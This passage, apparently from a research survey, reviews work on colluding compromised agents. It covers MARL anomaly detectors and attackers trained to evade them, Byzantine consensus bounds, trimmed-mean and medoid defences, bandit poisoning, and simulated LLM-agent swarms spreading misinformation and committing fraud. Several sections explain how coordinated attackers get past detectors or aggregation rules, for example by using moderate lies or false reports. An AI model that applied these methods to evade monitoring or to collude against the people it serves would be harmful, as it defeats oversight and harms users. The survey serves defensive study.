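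Kazari and colleagues tested it on two StarCraft maps (2s3z and MMM), a pursuit game and Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid. Each test had one compromised agent. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Against an attacker trained only to minimise the team's reward, the AUC was 1 on both StarCraft maps and about 0.98 in the other two games. On MMM, detection took fewer than ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms.

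Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers to evade the detector, using knowledge of how it worked and reducing their reward when they looked abnormal. These attackers were harder to detect but usually did less harm. The exception was in Level-Based Foraging, where one attack did as much harm as the unrestricted attacker, but the detector caught it only about 20 per cent of the time. The researchers give two possible explanations: agents whose observations have little in common cannot predict one another well, and a small deviation can ruin a task that requires very precise cooperation.

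A successor, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extends the method to continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to its joints. It predicts a multivariate normal distribution over a teammate's next action. If the prediction is right and the action has d components, the score has a known mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2, however much the situation changes. The detector can therefore use CUSUM, a standard procedure that adds up deviations over time. For scores below the expected mean, it computes

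$$c_t=\max\left(0,\ c_{t-1}+\frac{m-z_t}{\sigma}-w\right)$$

where m and σ are the expected mean and standard deviation, w is a tolerance, and the detector raises an alarm when c passes a threshold. With a tolerance of 0.5, an attacker whose scores lie one standard deviation below the mean adds 0.5 per step on average, and reaches a threshold of 10 after about 20 steps. A second sum catches scores that are too high, from an agent that behaves more predictably than usual.

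The 2025 detector had an AUC above 0.99 against the most harmful attack in all four test environments. Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape it. But in Multiwalker, where robots carry a load together, the AUC was only 0.674 against an attack that slightly altered the victim's chosen actions. That attack lowered the team's average reward from −12.7 to −42.7, nearly a third of the loss caused by the most harmful attack.

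### Patterns across several members

Kazari and colleagues also tested the detector with two compromised members and required it to detect both. The AUC was at least 0.98 against both attacks they tried. They had expected this because the detector scores each member separately, so a second victim does not change how it scores the first. However, the test provides little evidence about collusion. In Multiwalker, the most harmful attack lowered the team's reward to −107.6 with one victim and −109.6 with two, so the second victim did little further harm. The paper describes no attack in which the two victims coordinate to avoid detection.

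Scoring members one at a time can miss harm that depends on a combination of actions. Suppose two loyal Marines can fire at either of two enemies. They nearly always pick the same one, but to an observer each enemy is equally likely to be the target. Now suppose two insiders replace them and always fire at different enemies, with each insider still choosing each enemy half the time. Their fire no longer concentrates, but each insider's actions, considered alone, are as likely as a loyal Marine's, so the detector gives both insiders a score of 0 at every step. A detector that compared the two would soon flag them, because loyal Marines would almost never split their fire ten times in a row.

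In practice, the observer might be able to use its allies' last actions. A predictor could learn from them that loyal Marines keep firing at a target their teammates have already chosen, and it would then flag an insider that persistently chose a different one. A pattern would escape the predictor completely only if it were confined to simultaneous choices and left no trace in earlier observations.

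Checking combinations directly requires many comparisons, since a team of ten contains 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. Each additional comparison is another chance of a false alarm, so the detector would need stricter thresholds or more evidence before acting.

Insiders can also exploit a detector that runs on the agents themselves. The simplest rule in the 2025 paper treats a member as compromised as soon as one teammate flags it. In a real team, a single insider could then get a loyal member excluded with a false report. Requiring two reports would stop a lone insider, but two colluding insiders could still make both. Requiring more reports prevents this but slows detection, and it fails if too few loyal members can observe the suspect. The experiments count only reports from uncompromised agents, which avoids the problem.

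None of the defence experiments described here tests a team against permanent insiders that share their observations. Wolfpack's controller has more information than such insiders would, but it acts only briefly and has a different kind of access. Niu and colleagues ran a detector on insiders with a shared channel, but did not test a defence that responds when the detector flags an agent. A direct test would be feasible because the Wolfpack and CAMA experiments both used 8m, MMM and 1c3s5z. An experimenter could replace two members of a WALL or IBAL team with CAMA insiders, train the insiders against that team with and without their shared channel, and compare both results with those from replacing the same two members with idle units.

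## Colluding members in networks that learn by exchanging messages

Since the early 1980s, researchers in distributed computing, the study of computers that cooperate by sending messages, have considered cases where several malicious computers collude. Some of the field's results also apply to agents that learn by exchanging estimates.

### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) compares an unreliable computer system to an army whose generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order, attack or retreat, to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he sent. A traitor may tell different generals different things. The messages are "oral", meaning a lieutenant who passes on an order can misreport it and nobody can check.

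With m traitors, no method works unless there are at least 3m + 1 generals, so three generals are too few for one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying about a loyal commander, in which case Lieutenant 1 must attack, or the commander is the traitor and sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives an order to retreat must retreat, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

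A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows of. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others still has two true reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants report truthfully, so they all take the majority of the same three orders.

Lamport and colleagues extended the impossibility result to larger armies by having each of three generals simulate up to m generals. A method that let 3m generals cope with m traitors would also let three generals cope with one, which is impossible. A single traitor controls what all m simulated traitors say, so they share a plan and all their information. The method for 3m + 1 generals works however the traitors behave, including when they fully collude. But the bound does not show how much collusion helps the traitors,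 because it has no separate version for traitors who act independently.

Protection against more traitors also takes many more messages, because the lieutenants must cross-check one another's reports in several rounds. With the published method, four generals with one traitor need 9 messages, and seven with two traitors need 156. If the generals sign their messages, and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed, the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors. Lamport and colleagues still let traitors forge one another's signatures, expressly to allow for collusion.

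### Connectivity with and without collusion

Sensors or vehicles often settle on a common number, such as a speed, by repeated averaging. At each step, every agent replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours'. Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo (2010), in *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks*, describe such a network by

$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t)+u(t)$$

where x lists the agents' values, A contains the averaging weights, and u contains the errors that misbehaving agents add. If nobody intervenes, a single agent that always sends the same number eventually draws all the others to it.

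The paper works out when every honest agent can identify the misbehaving ones from the values it receives. At one extreme, faulty agents know nothing about the network or about other faults. At the other, malicious agents know the network's structure and state and may collude. Identification depends on the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. Identifying k faulty agents requires a connectivity of at least k + 1, and identifying k malicious agents requires at least 2k + 1. These levels are sufficient for almost every choice of averaging weights.

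| Misbehaving agents | Connectivity needed if they are faulty | Connectivity needed if they are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |

The 2k arises because an observer must rule out every other group of k agents that could have caused what it observes. The culprits and a group of innocent suspects together number up to 2k. If these agents separate the observer from part of the network, the culprits may be able to choose errors that the innocent group could also have caused. Random faults would almost never produce such errors.

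The gap between the two columns reflects more than collusion. Identifying a lone agent requires a connectivity of 3 if it is malicious but only 2 if it is faulty, even though it has nobody to collude with. That difference must come from the malicious agent's knowledge of the network and its intent to deceive. With two or more agents, the bounds do not show how much of the gap comes from these advantages and how much from collusion.

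One of Pasqualetti and colleagues' examples isolates collusion better. Agents 1 and 2 add errors that are always equal and opposite. If all values start at zero, the errors cancel out before they reach agent 6 or its neighbours, so agent 6 observes nothing unusual. The paper proves that a single agent could not hide this way, because when the starting values are known, any error it adds eventually shows up in what every observer receives. The pair can fix their errors in advance, for instance at +1 and −1, so they need a common plan but no shared information. Errors chosen independently would almost never cancel exactly.

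Identifying culprits is demanding even in a sufficiently connected network. In the paper's exact method, each agent must know the whole network and run a test for every group of k + 1 other agents. In a network of 20, there are 171 such groups for one culprit, 969 for two and 3,876 for three. The defender's task in this model is also easier in one respect than in the Byzantine generals problem, because each agent sends the same value to all its neighbours.

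### One agent that refuses to average

In consensus-based MARL, agents use this kind of averaging to learn without a central trainer. Each agent receives a private reward, and the team tries to maximise the average of all the rewards. Each agent estimates that average and the team's value function, adjusts both estimates slightly using its own reward, then averages their parameters with its neighbours'. This spreads information about everyone's rewards through the network, although no agent reveals its reward directly.

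Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that a single agent can make the whole network learn to maximise that agent's reward. The attacker follows the ordinary algorithm but skips the averaging step, so it influences its neighbours without being influenced by them. The other agents' estimates then converge to the attacker's.

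In another simulation, five agents had to reach separate targets on a six-by-six grid without colliding. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their targets in the normal network, but only the attacker did in the attacked network.

The proof assumes exactly one attacker, and Figura and colleagues mention larger groups without studying them. In the simpler consensus network, two agents that never change their number draw everyone to it if they hold the same one, but leave the others somewhere in between if they don't. This suggests that a second attacker may weaken the first unless they agree on what to promote.

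### How two attackers get past a trimmed mean

A popular defence is the trimmed mean. Each agent sorts the values it receives, drops the H largest and the H smallest, and averages the rest. H is the largest number of attackers the defender expects.

Suppose five honest agents send 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, and the receiver drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. If two attackers push in opposite directions by sending 4 and 16, the receiver drops both and the mean is 10. If both send 16, the receiver drops only one of them, along with the honest 9, and the mean of the remaining 10, 10, 10, 11 and 16 is 11.4.

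| Values from attackers | Mean after dropping one from each end | Mean after dropping two from each end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 10.25 | 10 |
| 4 and 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 and 16 | 11.4 | 10.33 |

Two attackers who pull in opposite directions do less harm here than one alone. If each picked 4 or 16 by a private coin toss, they would pick the same value half the time, and the average error would be 0.7. Agreeing on a direction beforehand doubles the average error to 1.4, even if the attackers share no information while they act. They may also choose the same direction without planning to, since two attackers built separately to inflate an estimate would both send high values.

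If the receiver drops only one value from each end, the attackers can do unlimited harm. When both send 1,000, one of these values survives and the mean is 208.2. Dropping two from each end removes both attackers' values, however extreme they are. The remaining values, 10, 10 and 11, have a mean of 10.33 rather than 10 because the receiver has also dropped two honest values from the bottom and none from the top. A larger H also discards more data, with four of the seven values lost when H is 2.

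### Trimming estimates with many parameters

Learning agents usually send many parameters, and trimming each one separately can let an attacker push the team's estimate outside the range of the honest agents' rewards. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, illustrate this with three honest agents and one attacker. The honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state, and −3, −2 and −1 in another. They estimate the team's average reward with two parameters, a starting level and the change between the states. The attacker always sends a level of 5 and a change of −10. The honest agents drop the highest and lowest value of each parameter, but the attacker's values change which honest values remain, so the estimate for the first state ends up above 3, higher than any honest agent's reward there.

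Their remedy is to reduce each neighbour's message to one number before trimming. For the value estimate, agent i computes

$$e_{ij}=\frac{\phi\cdot(v_j-v_i)}{\alpha\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2}$$

Here vⱼ is the list of parameters that neighbour j sends, vᵢ is agent i's own list before the update, φ is a list of numbers describing the current state, and α is the learning rate. An honest agent's latest update changes its parameters only in the direction of φ, so if the two agents had the same parameters beforehand, e equals the error that neighbour j found in its estimate. Agent i then drops the H largest and H smallest of these errors and corrects its own parameters by the average of the rest. An attacker can send any list, but the list affects the result only through the single number e, and only if e is not dropped.

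The guarantee allows at most H Byzantine agents among each honest agent's neighbours. The network must also be (2H + 1)-robust, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member that receives messages from at least 2H + 1 agents outside its group. That member drops at most 2H values, so it keeps at least one from outside its group. Under these conditions, the honest agents' estimates converge to a common value within fixed limits. Their policies approach the neighbourhood of a local optimum if the attackers' policies eventually stop changing. The proof covers linear estimates, and the paper tests a neural-network version only in simulation.

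Because Byzantine agents may do anything, the guarantee also holds against agents that collude. Figura and colleagues posted this result in November 2021, more than four years before the CAMA preprint, but they do not measure the added effect of collusion. The limit H applies to each neighbourhood, so the attackers' positions matter as well as their number. With H at 1, a large network can tolerate many attackers if each honest agent has at most one as a neighbour, but two attackers next to the same honest agent exceed the limit. Colluding attackers could therefore gain by choosing their positions together.

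### Aggregation by medoid

In 2022, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, mostly at Vanderbilt University, proposed a method that does not require the defender to guess the number of attackers. In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, each agent adopts the medoid of the parameter lists in its neighbourhood, including its own. The medoid is the list with the smallest total distance to the others. For single numbers, it is a median. In the example with two attackers at 16, the medoid is 10, because its total distance to the other values is 14, while the total for 16 is 30.

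A smoother version, the soft-medoid, averages all the lists but gives less weight to those far from the rest. If Dᵢ is the total distance of list i from the others, its weight is

$$s_i=\frac{e^{-D_i/T}}{\sum_q e^{-D_q/T}}$$

where a higher temperature T makes the weights more equal. The temperatures in the paper's experiments were 0.1, 1 and 10. In the example with two attackers at 16, the soft-medoid is 10.11 at T = 1 and 10.55 at T = 10. If both attackers send 40 instead, the result at T = 10 falls to 10.07, because their values now have almost no weight. Colluding attackers may therefore do more harm with a moderate lie than with an extreme one.

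Bhowmick and colleagues prove that an agent's estimates stay bounded, though not necessarily correct, as long as healthy members outnumber attacked ones in its neighbourhood. The proof assumes that attackers' parameters are infinitely far from everyone else's, but they acknowledge that a realistic attacker would stay closer and keep some weight. They prove convergence only for the case with no attacker.

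In the experiments, eight agents each learned to control a simulated robot, and the adversary altered what agent 6 shared in order to harm agent 0. Agent 0 combined its own parameters with those of agents 5 and 6. Two of these three sets were healthy, but a second attacker at agent 5 would have reversed that majority. Four of the eight agents had only one neighbour each, so one corrupted neighbour would have removed their healthy majority. The adversary's two strategies were designed to defeat averaging and the median, not the medoid, which makes the tests easier for the new method.

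Bhowmick and colleagues point out that two attackers lose the advantage of acting together if one corrupts the parameters of the value estimates and the other corrupts those of the policies. The agents aggregate the two kinds of parameters separately, so each aggregation contains corrupted parameters from only one attacker. Two attackers would be more dangerous if both corrupted the same kind.

### Misleading a whole group through one member

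Pooled information is also a weakness in the multi-armed bandit, a simpler learning problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. Over T rounds, M agents that share all their results can limit the total reward they lose while learning to the order of K log T, compared with MK log T if each learns alone. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied how an outsider could exploit this sharing by altering the rewards that a few honest agents observe.

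When all the agents have the same arms, the outsider needs to interfere with only one agent. It picks a target arm, which may be the worst one. Whenever the chosen agent tries a different arm, the outsider lowers the reward that agent observes, until the group's pooled average for that arm is clearly below the target's. All the agents then avoid that arm, so the outsider seldom has to act again.

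Zuo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this makes every agent choose the target arm in almost every round. The total change to the rewards is of order K log T, regardless of the number of agents, and going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles log T. The outsider therefore doesn't need to corrupt a second agent, although doing so might let it spread the alterations more thinly.

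Groups whose members have different arms are harder to mislead. Suppose one agent can choose arms 1 and 2, another can choose arms 2 and 3, and lower-numbered arms are better. To keep the first agent away from its best arm, the outsider must drive it to arm 2. But arm 2 is the second agent's best, and the first agent would keep sharing good results from it, which would draw the second agent back. Misleading both agents for most of the game would require altering rewards throughout, and the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to T.

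For such groups, Zuo and colleagues give a procedure for finding victims who can be misled together with only small changes to rewards. It finds at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the largest possible number. A second procedure selects a few agents whose altered rewards will affect all these victims. The outsider controls every alteration, so the corrupted agents in effect follow a common plan, although they are honest and unaware of it. The guarantee applies to this central control and does not measure what several independent attackers could do.

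### When harm comes through actions

Trimming and medoids work because honest agents estimate the same quantity, so a value far from the others is suspicious. A team in SMAC has no comparable set of numbers to filter, because loyal members often have good reason to act differently. On the MMM map, for example, a loyal Medivac is an outlier because it heals while everyone else shoots. A team with frozen policies also exchanges no parameters while it fights, and loyal agents cannot undo a teammate's retreat the way they could ignore a false number.

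Agreement among the loyal members also does not make up for the missing fighters. Byzantine agreement with two traitors requires at least seven participants, so if two of eight Marines are traitors, the six loyal ones could always agree on which enemy to shoot, given a suitable message channel. They would still be fighting six against eight. With three traitors, agreement would no longer be guaranteed, because it would require at least ten participants.

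The learning guarantees also do not cover this kind of harm. Bhowmick and colleagues place each agent in a separate environment, where its actions cannot affect the others. In the trimming method of Figura and colleagues, Byzantine agents may act harmfully in a shared environment, but the honest agents only try to learn the best policy available while the attackers are present, so the guarantee could hold even if that policy lost every battle. Figura and colleagues describe resilience against harmful policies as difficult to achieve because the agents do not know one another's policies. They also assume that every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions during training, and that honest agents keep learning under attack, which a team with frozen policies cannot do.

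The Bayesian-game defence does deal with harmful actions, but it allows for only one traitor at a time.

The older results would be more useful once team members report one another, because a Byzantine agreement method could ensure that all loyal members exclude the same suspect, even if colluding insiders send them conflicting reports. Excluding the right suspect would still depend on how well loyal members can recognise sabotage from what they observe.

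## Coordinated accounts in social-bot networks

A social bot is a software-run account that poses as a person. Niu and colleagues list social-bot networks among the settings where a collusive attack could occur. They cite *Socialbots on Fire* (Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee, 2021) and assert that such networks "can be abstracted as c-MARL systems", but do not show how. Applying their model would require identifying a team, a reward that all its members share, and the members who work against the team.

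### Bots as a team and bots as insiders

In a typical campaign, an operator runs many bots that push the same message to the public. These bots are a team, and their shared reward might be the number of people they reach. No bot works against that reward, so the team has no insiders. The platform's other users are not a team and have no common score for the bots to lower. CAMA measures harm as the drop in a team's return, so a researcher would need a substitute measure here, such as how many users believe a false claim.

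Part of the model still fits social bots. Like CAMA's insiders, the bots face a Dec-POMDP of their own, so it makes sense to ask how much of their harm comes from their number, a common plan and shared information. Unlike the insiders, however, they don't replace loyal members, and nobody has learned to rely on them.

Bots resemble insiders much more closely when they join a group with a common goal, such as volunteer moderators, product reviewers or fact-checkers. If the goal is to label misleading posts correctly, for instance, a bot can lower everyone's result just by voting. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) touch on this danger in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They propose optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from coordinated bots, and suggest pooling users' feedback as an early warning, but concede that malicious accounts could corrupt the system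 with false reports.

A hypothetical example illustrates the three effects in such a group. Nine moderators decide by majority vote whether a post is misleading, and each loyal moderator is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A fully loyal panel is right 98.0 per cent of the time. If two members leave, the remaining seven are still right 96.7 per cent of the time. If those two instead stay, know the right answer and always vote against it, the figure falls to 85.2 per cent. Most of the harm here comes from the false votes rather than the missing members, whereas in StarCraft losing two fighters is serious in itself.

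A common plan matters if the two insiders vote falsely on only one post in ten and judge the rest as loyal moderators do. The panel errs on 2.7 per cent of posts if they choose their targets separately, because their false votes seldom coincide, and on 3.2 per cent if they agree on the same targets. A loyal panel errs on 2.0 per cent, so planning raises the extra errors from about 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Sharing observations would add nothing in this example, because both insiders already know the right answers and the list of targets.

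### One bot made of two learning agents

The study by Le and colleagues, which Niu and colleagues cite, uses cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, but its two agents are parts of a single bot. One chooses the type of activity (a post, a re-share, a reply or a mention), and the other chooses which user to try to win as a follower. They share a reward based on how many users a message could reach through the bot's followers. Le and colleagues calculate this number with the independent cascade model, in which each user who receives a message has one chance to pass it on to each of their followers, with a fixed probability.

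Le and colleagues trained the two agents on synthetic networks and tested them on 90 real networks of at most 1,500 accounts each, which they traced from popular articles on Twitter in early 2021. The trained bot gained up to 18 per cent more influence than bots that chose their followers by standard methods. Both agents work for the bot's owner and neither sabotages the other, so the study involves no insider and no collusion between accounts.

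In a further test, Le and colleagues joined the 90 networks into one with 135,000 accounts and assigned one trained bot to each part. The bots again outperformed the comparison methods, especially later in the run. Because the experimenters had already divided the network among the bots, the test cannot show what a second bot adds in the same community, or whether the bots would do better with a shared plan. A plan might help by reducing the overlap between their audiences. Two bots that each reach a random half of a community reach about three quarters of it together, while two that divide it between them reach everyone. Le and colleagues leave bots that work together towards a common goal to future research.

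### More accounts, or more exposure

Recent work replaces such bots with accounts run by language models, which can write their own posts and hold conversations. Schroeder and colleagues call a group of these accounts a malicious AI swarm if its members keep stable identities and memories, pursue shared objectives in varied words, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. Their article in *Science* is a policy argument and reports no experiment. Their main concern is false consensus. A crowd's combined judgement is valuable only if its members judge independently, and a hundred accounts with one controller can look like independent people.

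*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how the size of a malicious group affects its influence in a simulated social network. By default, the network had 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones that spread false news stories, and the researchers ran each experiment ten times. When they varied the malicious group from 1 to 100 members and held the number of initial posts constant, ordinary agents liked, commented on and reposted the group's posts more as the group grew, though each additional member added less in the larger groups. They also report that, with the group's total number of interactions kept equal, a single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, while more than ten increased it.

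These results do not show the effect of group size alone, because members of the larger groups could recognise one another's posts and read one another's notes on what had worked, which a lone agent cannot do. As in the CuDA2 experiments, adding members also added opportunities to coordinate.

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, controlled for how often people see the message, which usually grows with the number of accounts. Twelve honest agents discussed a question of platform policy for six rounds. In one condition, a single hostile account argued for one side, and in another, four accounts did so from the same instructions. In both, each honest agent saw exactly one hostile post per round after the first, for a total of 60 viewings per trial.

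The researchers preregistered their analysis and ran 448 trials, including some without hostile accounts. They measured opinions on a scale from −3 to +3. The difference in effect between four hostile accounts and one was not statistically significant in either group of models tested. With four smaller models, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than one (95 per cent confidence interval −0.009 to 0.125). With three larger models, four accounts moved it 0.040 points less than one (−0.113 to 0.035).

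If more accounts do more harm, they may do it mainly by reaching more people more often. They might also create a false consensus, which the experiment did not test. A false consensus normally appears when several accounts agree at the same moment, but each agent saw only one hostile post per round. The four accounts also could not communicate with each other, so the result provides little evidence about planning or sharing.

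*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated financial fraud. Ten malicious agents tried to persuade 100 ordinary ones to send them money, first through public posts and then in private messages. By the end, they had defrauded 18.0 per cent of the ordinary agents. With ten times as many agents of both kinds, the share was similar, at 16.5 per cent. The larger group was therefore no more effective per member, with about 1.7 victims per fraudster compared with 1.8 in the smaller group.

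Adding ordinary users while keeping the number of fraudsters at ten lowered the share of victims from 12.0 per cent of 100 users to 7.5 per cent of 200 and 1.4 per cent of 500. Ren, Zheng and colleagues conclude that a lower ratio of malicious agents reduces harm. But the number of victims rose from 12 to 15 before falling to 7, so the first drop in the percentage came entirely from the larger population.

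### Knowing one's teammates

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a common plan and holds the number of malicious accounts fixed. It simulates a political campaign with 40 ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, and 10 operators, which are accounts instructed to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The researchers ran each of three settings three times, for 50 rounds per run.

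In the common-goal setting, the operators shared an objective but did not know who else was working toward it. In the teammate setting, they received a list of their partners. In the collective setting, they also met in a private channel every five rounds, where they saw summaries of the campaign's performance and each proposed tactics. A separate agent combined the proposals into one strategy for all of them.

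| Average result | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Overlap in the posts that operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Re-shares per operator post by ordinary users | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments per operator post by ordinary users | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Posts and replies in the spread of one operator post | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

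Knowing their teammates led operators to promote one another far more consistently, and ordinary users re-shared their posts 36 per cent more often. When the operators made decisions collectively, the increase rose to 59 per cent. The number of comments and the diversity of the audience hardly changed.

The teammate list let operators coordinate tacitly, by recognising and copying one another's successful posts, although it contained neither a plan nor a report of what another account had observed. The collective setting added both joint planning and shared performance data, so its further gain combines the effects of planning and shared information. Even the common-goal operators had a minimal plan, since they all received the same instructions.

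Each setting also had only three runs, so Orlando and colleagues decline to test some of the differences. They report strong statistical significance for others, such as the overlap in re-shared posts, but they treat pairs of accounts from the same run as separate observations, even though the accounts in a run influence one another. Usman and Williamson avoid this problem by comparing whole runs. The share of all original posts with the campaign's hashtag rose by 0.12, from 0.42 to 0.54, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.19 across the common-goal runs.

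Ren, Xie and colleagues compared two ways of organising a malicious group. In one, a leader assigned tasks, and in the other, members watched and imitated one another. The leaderless groups drew more likes and reposts for false stories and sold more in a simulated market. The researchers suggest that a leader made the members' behaviour too uniform. The comparison shows that the form of coordination matters, but it does not show how much harm coordination adds, because both kinds of group coordinated. The leader ran on a language model, and a better leader might have reversed the result.

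### A private channel between fraudsters

The largest measured gain from collusion comes from the fraud simulation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues ran ten malicious agents, based on DeepSeek-R1, with and without a private channel, keeping all other settings the same. The agents defrauded 17 per cent of the ordinary users without the channel and 41 per cent with it. The share of their private conversations that ended in a payment rose from 35.0 to 60.2 per cent.

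This comparison excludes the effect of group size, because both groups had ten members with the same goal. It doesn't separate the other two effects, since the agents could use the channel both to share what they knew about a target and to agree on a strategy. One could separate them by letting the agents agree on a strategy before the simulation starts and then closing the channel. Any further gain from leaving the channel open would come from communication during the fraud, although the agents might still use it to revise their plan.

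The channel made a difference of 24 points, and chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Ren, Zheng and colleagues report results of 11, 12 and 15 per cent for what appears to be the same set-up with another model, DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that repeated runs differ by several points. But the size of the gain may depend heavily on the model. Agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive in private as those based on DeepSeek-R1, yet defrauded only 17 per cent of users even with a channel. Ren, Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek-R1's greater activity in public and its use of accomplices to make posts more visible.

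In a related test in the misinformation study, Ren, Xie and colleagues stopped malicious agents from reading one another's notes but let them keep their own. The group then did less harm and adapted less well after the platform put warning labels on its posts. The notes contained advice on tactics rather than raw observations, so they too combined information with planning. Members of such groups seem to have more to tell one another than CAMA's insiders did because, for example, one fraudster cannot see another's private conversation with a victim.

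In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, in which a hidden manager guided the operators' accounts. They compared each campaign with a run that had no operators. The difference measures the whole campaign's impact in the simulation, with all three effects combined, so the simulation's size does not necessarily make it more informative about collusion.

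### Detecting accounts by what they have in common

Most users of a platform act independently, so coordination itself can be a warning sign. *TeleTwin* (2026), which presents a simulated version of the messaging service Telegram, describes a general method that links accounts whose behaviour is unexpectedly similar, such as accounts that share the same content or hashtags, or act at nearly the same time. A group of accounts with many such links may have a common operator, even if each account looks normal on its own.

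Orlando and colleagues use a measure of this kind to compare two accounts, a and b, by the posts they re-share:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here aₖ is zero if account a did not re-share post k, and a positive weight if it did. The weight is lower for posts that many accounts re-share, because having a popular post in common is weak evidence of coordination. If two accounts each re-share ten posts of equal weight and have three in common, their similarity is 0.3. In the simulated campaign, average similarity was 0.28 to 0.35 among operators and 0.11 among ordinary users.

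Timing works similarly. Two accounts that each post in 20 randomly chosen minutes of a day will share about 0.3 minutes on average, so ten shared minutes would be very hard to explain by chance. But real posting times are not random, because events such as a football goal or an earthquake bring thousands of honest users online at once. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation, and Schroeder and colleagues list genuine grassroots campaigns among the hard cases.

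Large platforms also need strict thresholds. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly links one innocent pair in 10,000 would still produce about 50 false links. Combining signals helps reduce these errors. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a fake-review detector that can identify accounts that both post at the same times and write similarly.

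Similarity does not prove that accounts communicate. In the common-goal setting, where operators did not know their teammates, the average similarity of their posts was already 0.89, compared with 0.62 for ordinary users. It rose only to 0.91 with collective decisions. Most of the similarity therefore came from something the operators shared from the start, probably their instructions. This hardly matters to a platform looking for a common operator, but it matters for research on collusion because a detector's alarm cannot show whether the accounts share information.

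Detectors that work on older accounts may also fail on newer ones. According to *TeleTwin*, detectors trained on traditional data lost accuracy on a simulated network of bots run by language models. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends training detectors on data from past elections and testing them on current discussions. It also recommends including honest users who post as often as bots but show no signs of coordination, because a detector that has only learned to recognise frequent posting would flag them too.

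Group-level detection transfers poorly to a c-MARL team. Loyal Marines learn to fire at the same enemy at the same moment, so synchrony cannot distinguish them from insiders. A moderation panel raises a similar difficulty, since honest members often agree on an obvious case. Two members repeatedly making the same mistakes would be a more useful signal there, but someone must first establish the right answers.

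### Evidence from real campaigns

Coordinated campaigns exist outside simulations, but their effects are hard to measure. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2016 Twitter campaign run by human operators at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also aimed to spread distrust and uncertainty, so these findings do not prove that the campaign failed completely. They expect language models to remove some of the cost and speed limits on such campaigns.

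*TeleTwin* reports that researchers have documented networks of bots run by language models on real platforms. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human visitors. They infer that it mainly targets the software that gathers training data for language models. These cases show that operators can run many accounts or sites at once, but they don't measure how much the coordination adds to their effect, and they don't involve insiders in a group with a shared task.

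Usman and Williamson explain why observing real campaigns seldom shows what coordination itself adds. Coordinated campaigns usually also have more accounts, post more often, pick their targets and occupy better positions in the network. To estimate the effect of coordination, researchers would need records of who saw which posts, and would have to compare campaigns whose messages reached similar people equally often.

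## Coordinated players in markets and multi-player games

In a small game with known rules, one can calculate exactly how much coordination adds, which records of real campaigns seldom show. Game theorists have studied teams whose members share one goal and face a single opponent. Colluding insiders are such a team, and their opponent is whoever tries to limit the damage.

### What a shared coin toss is worth

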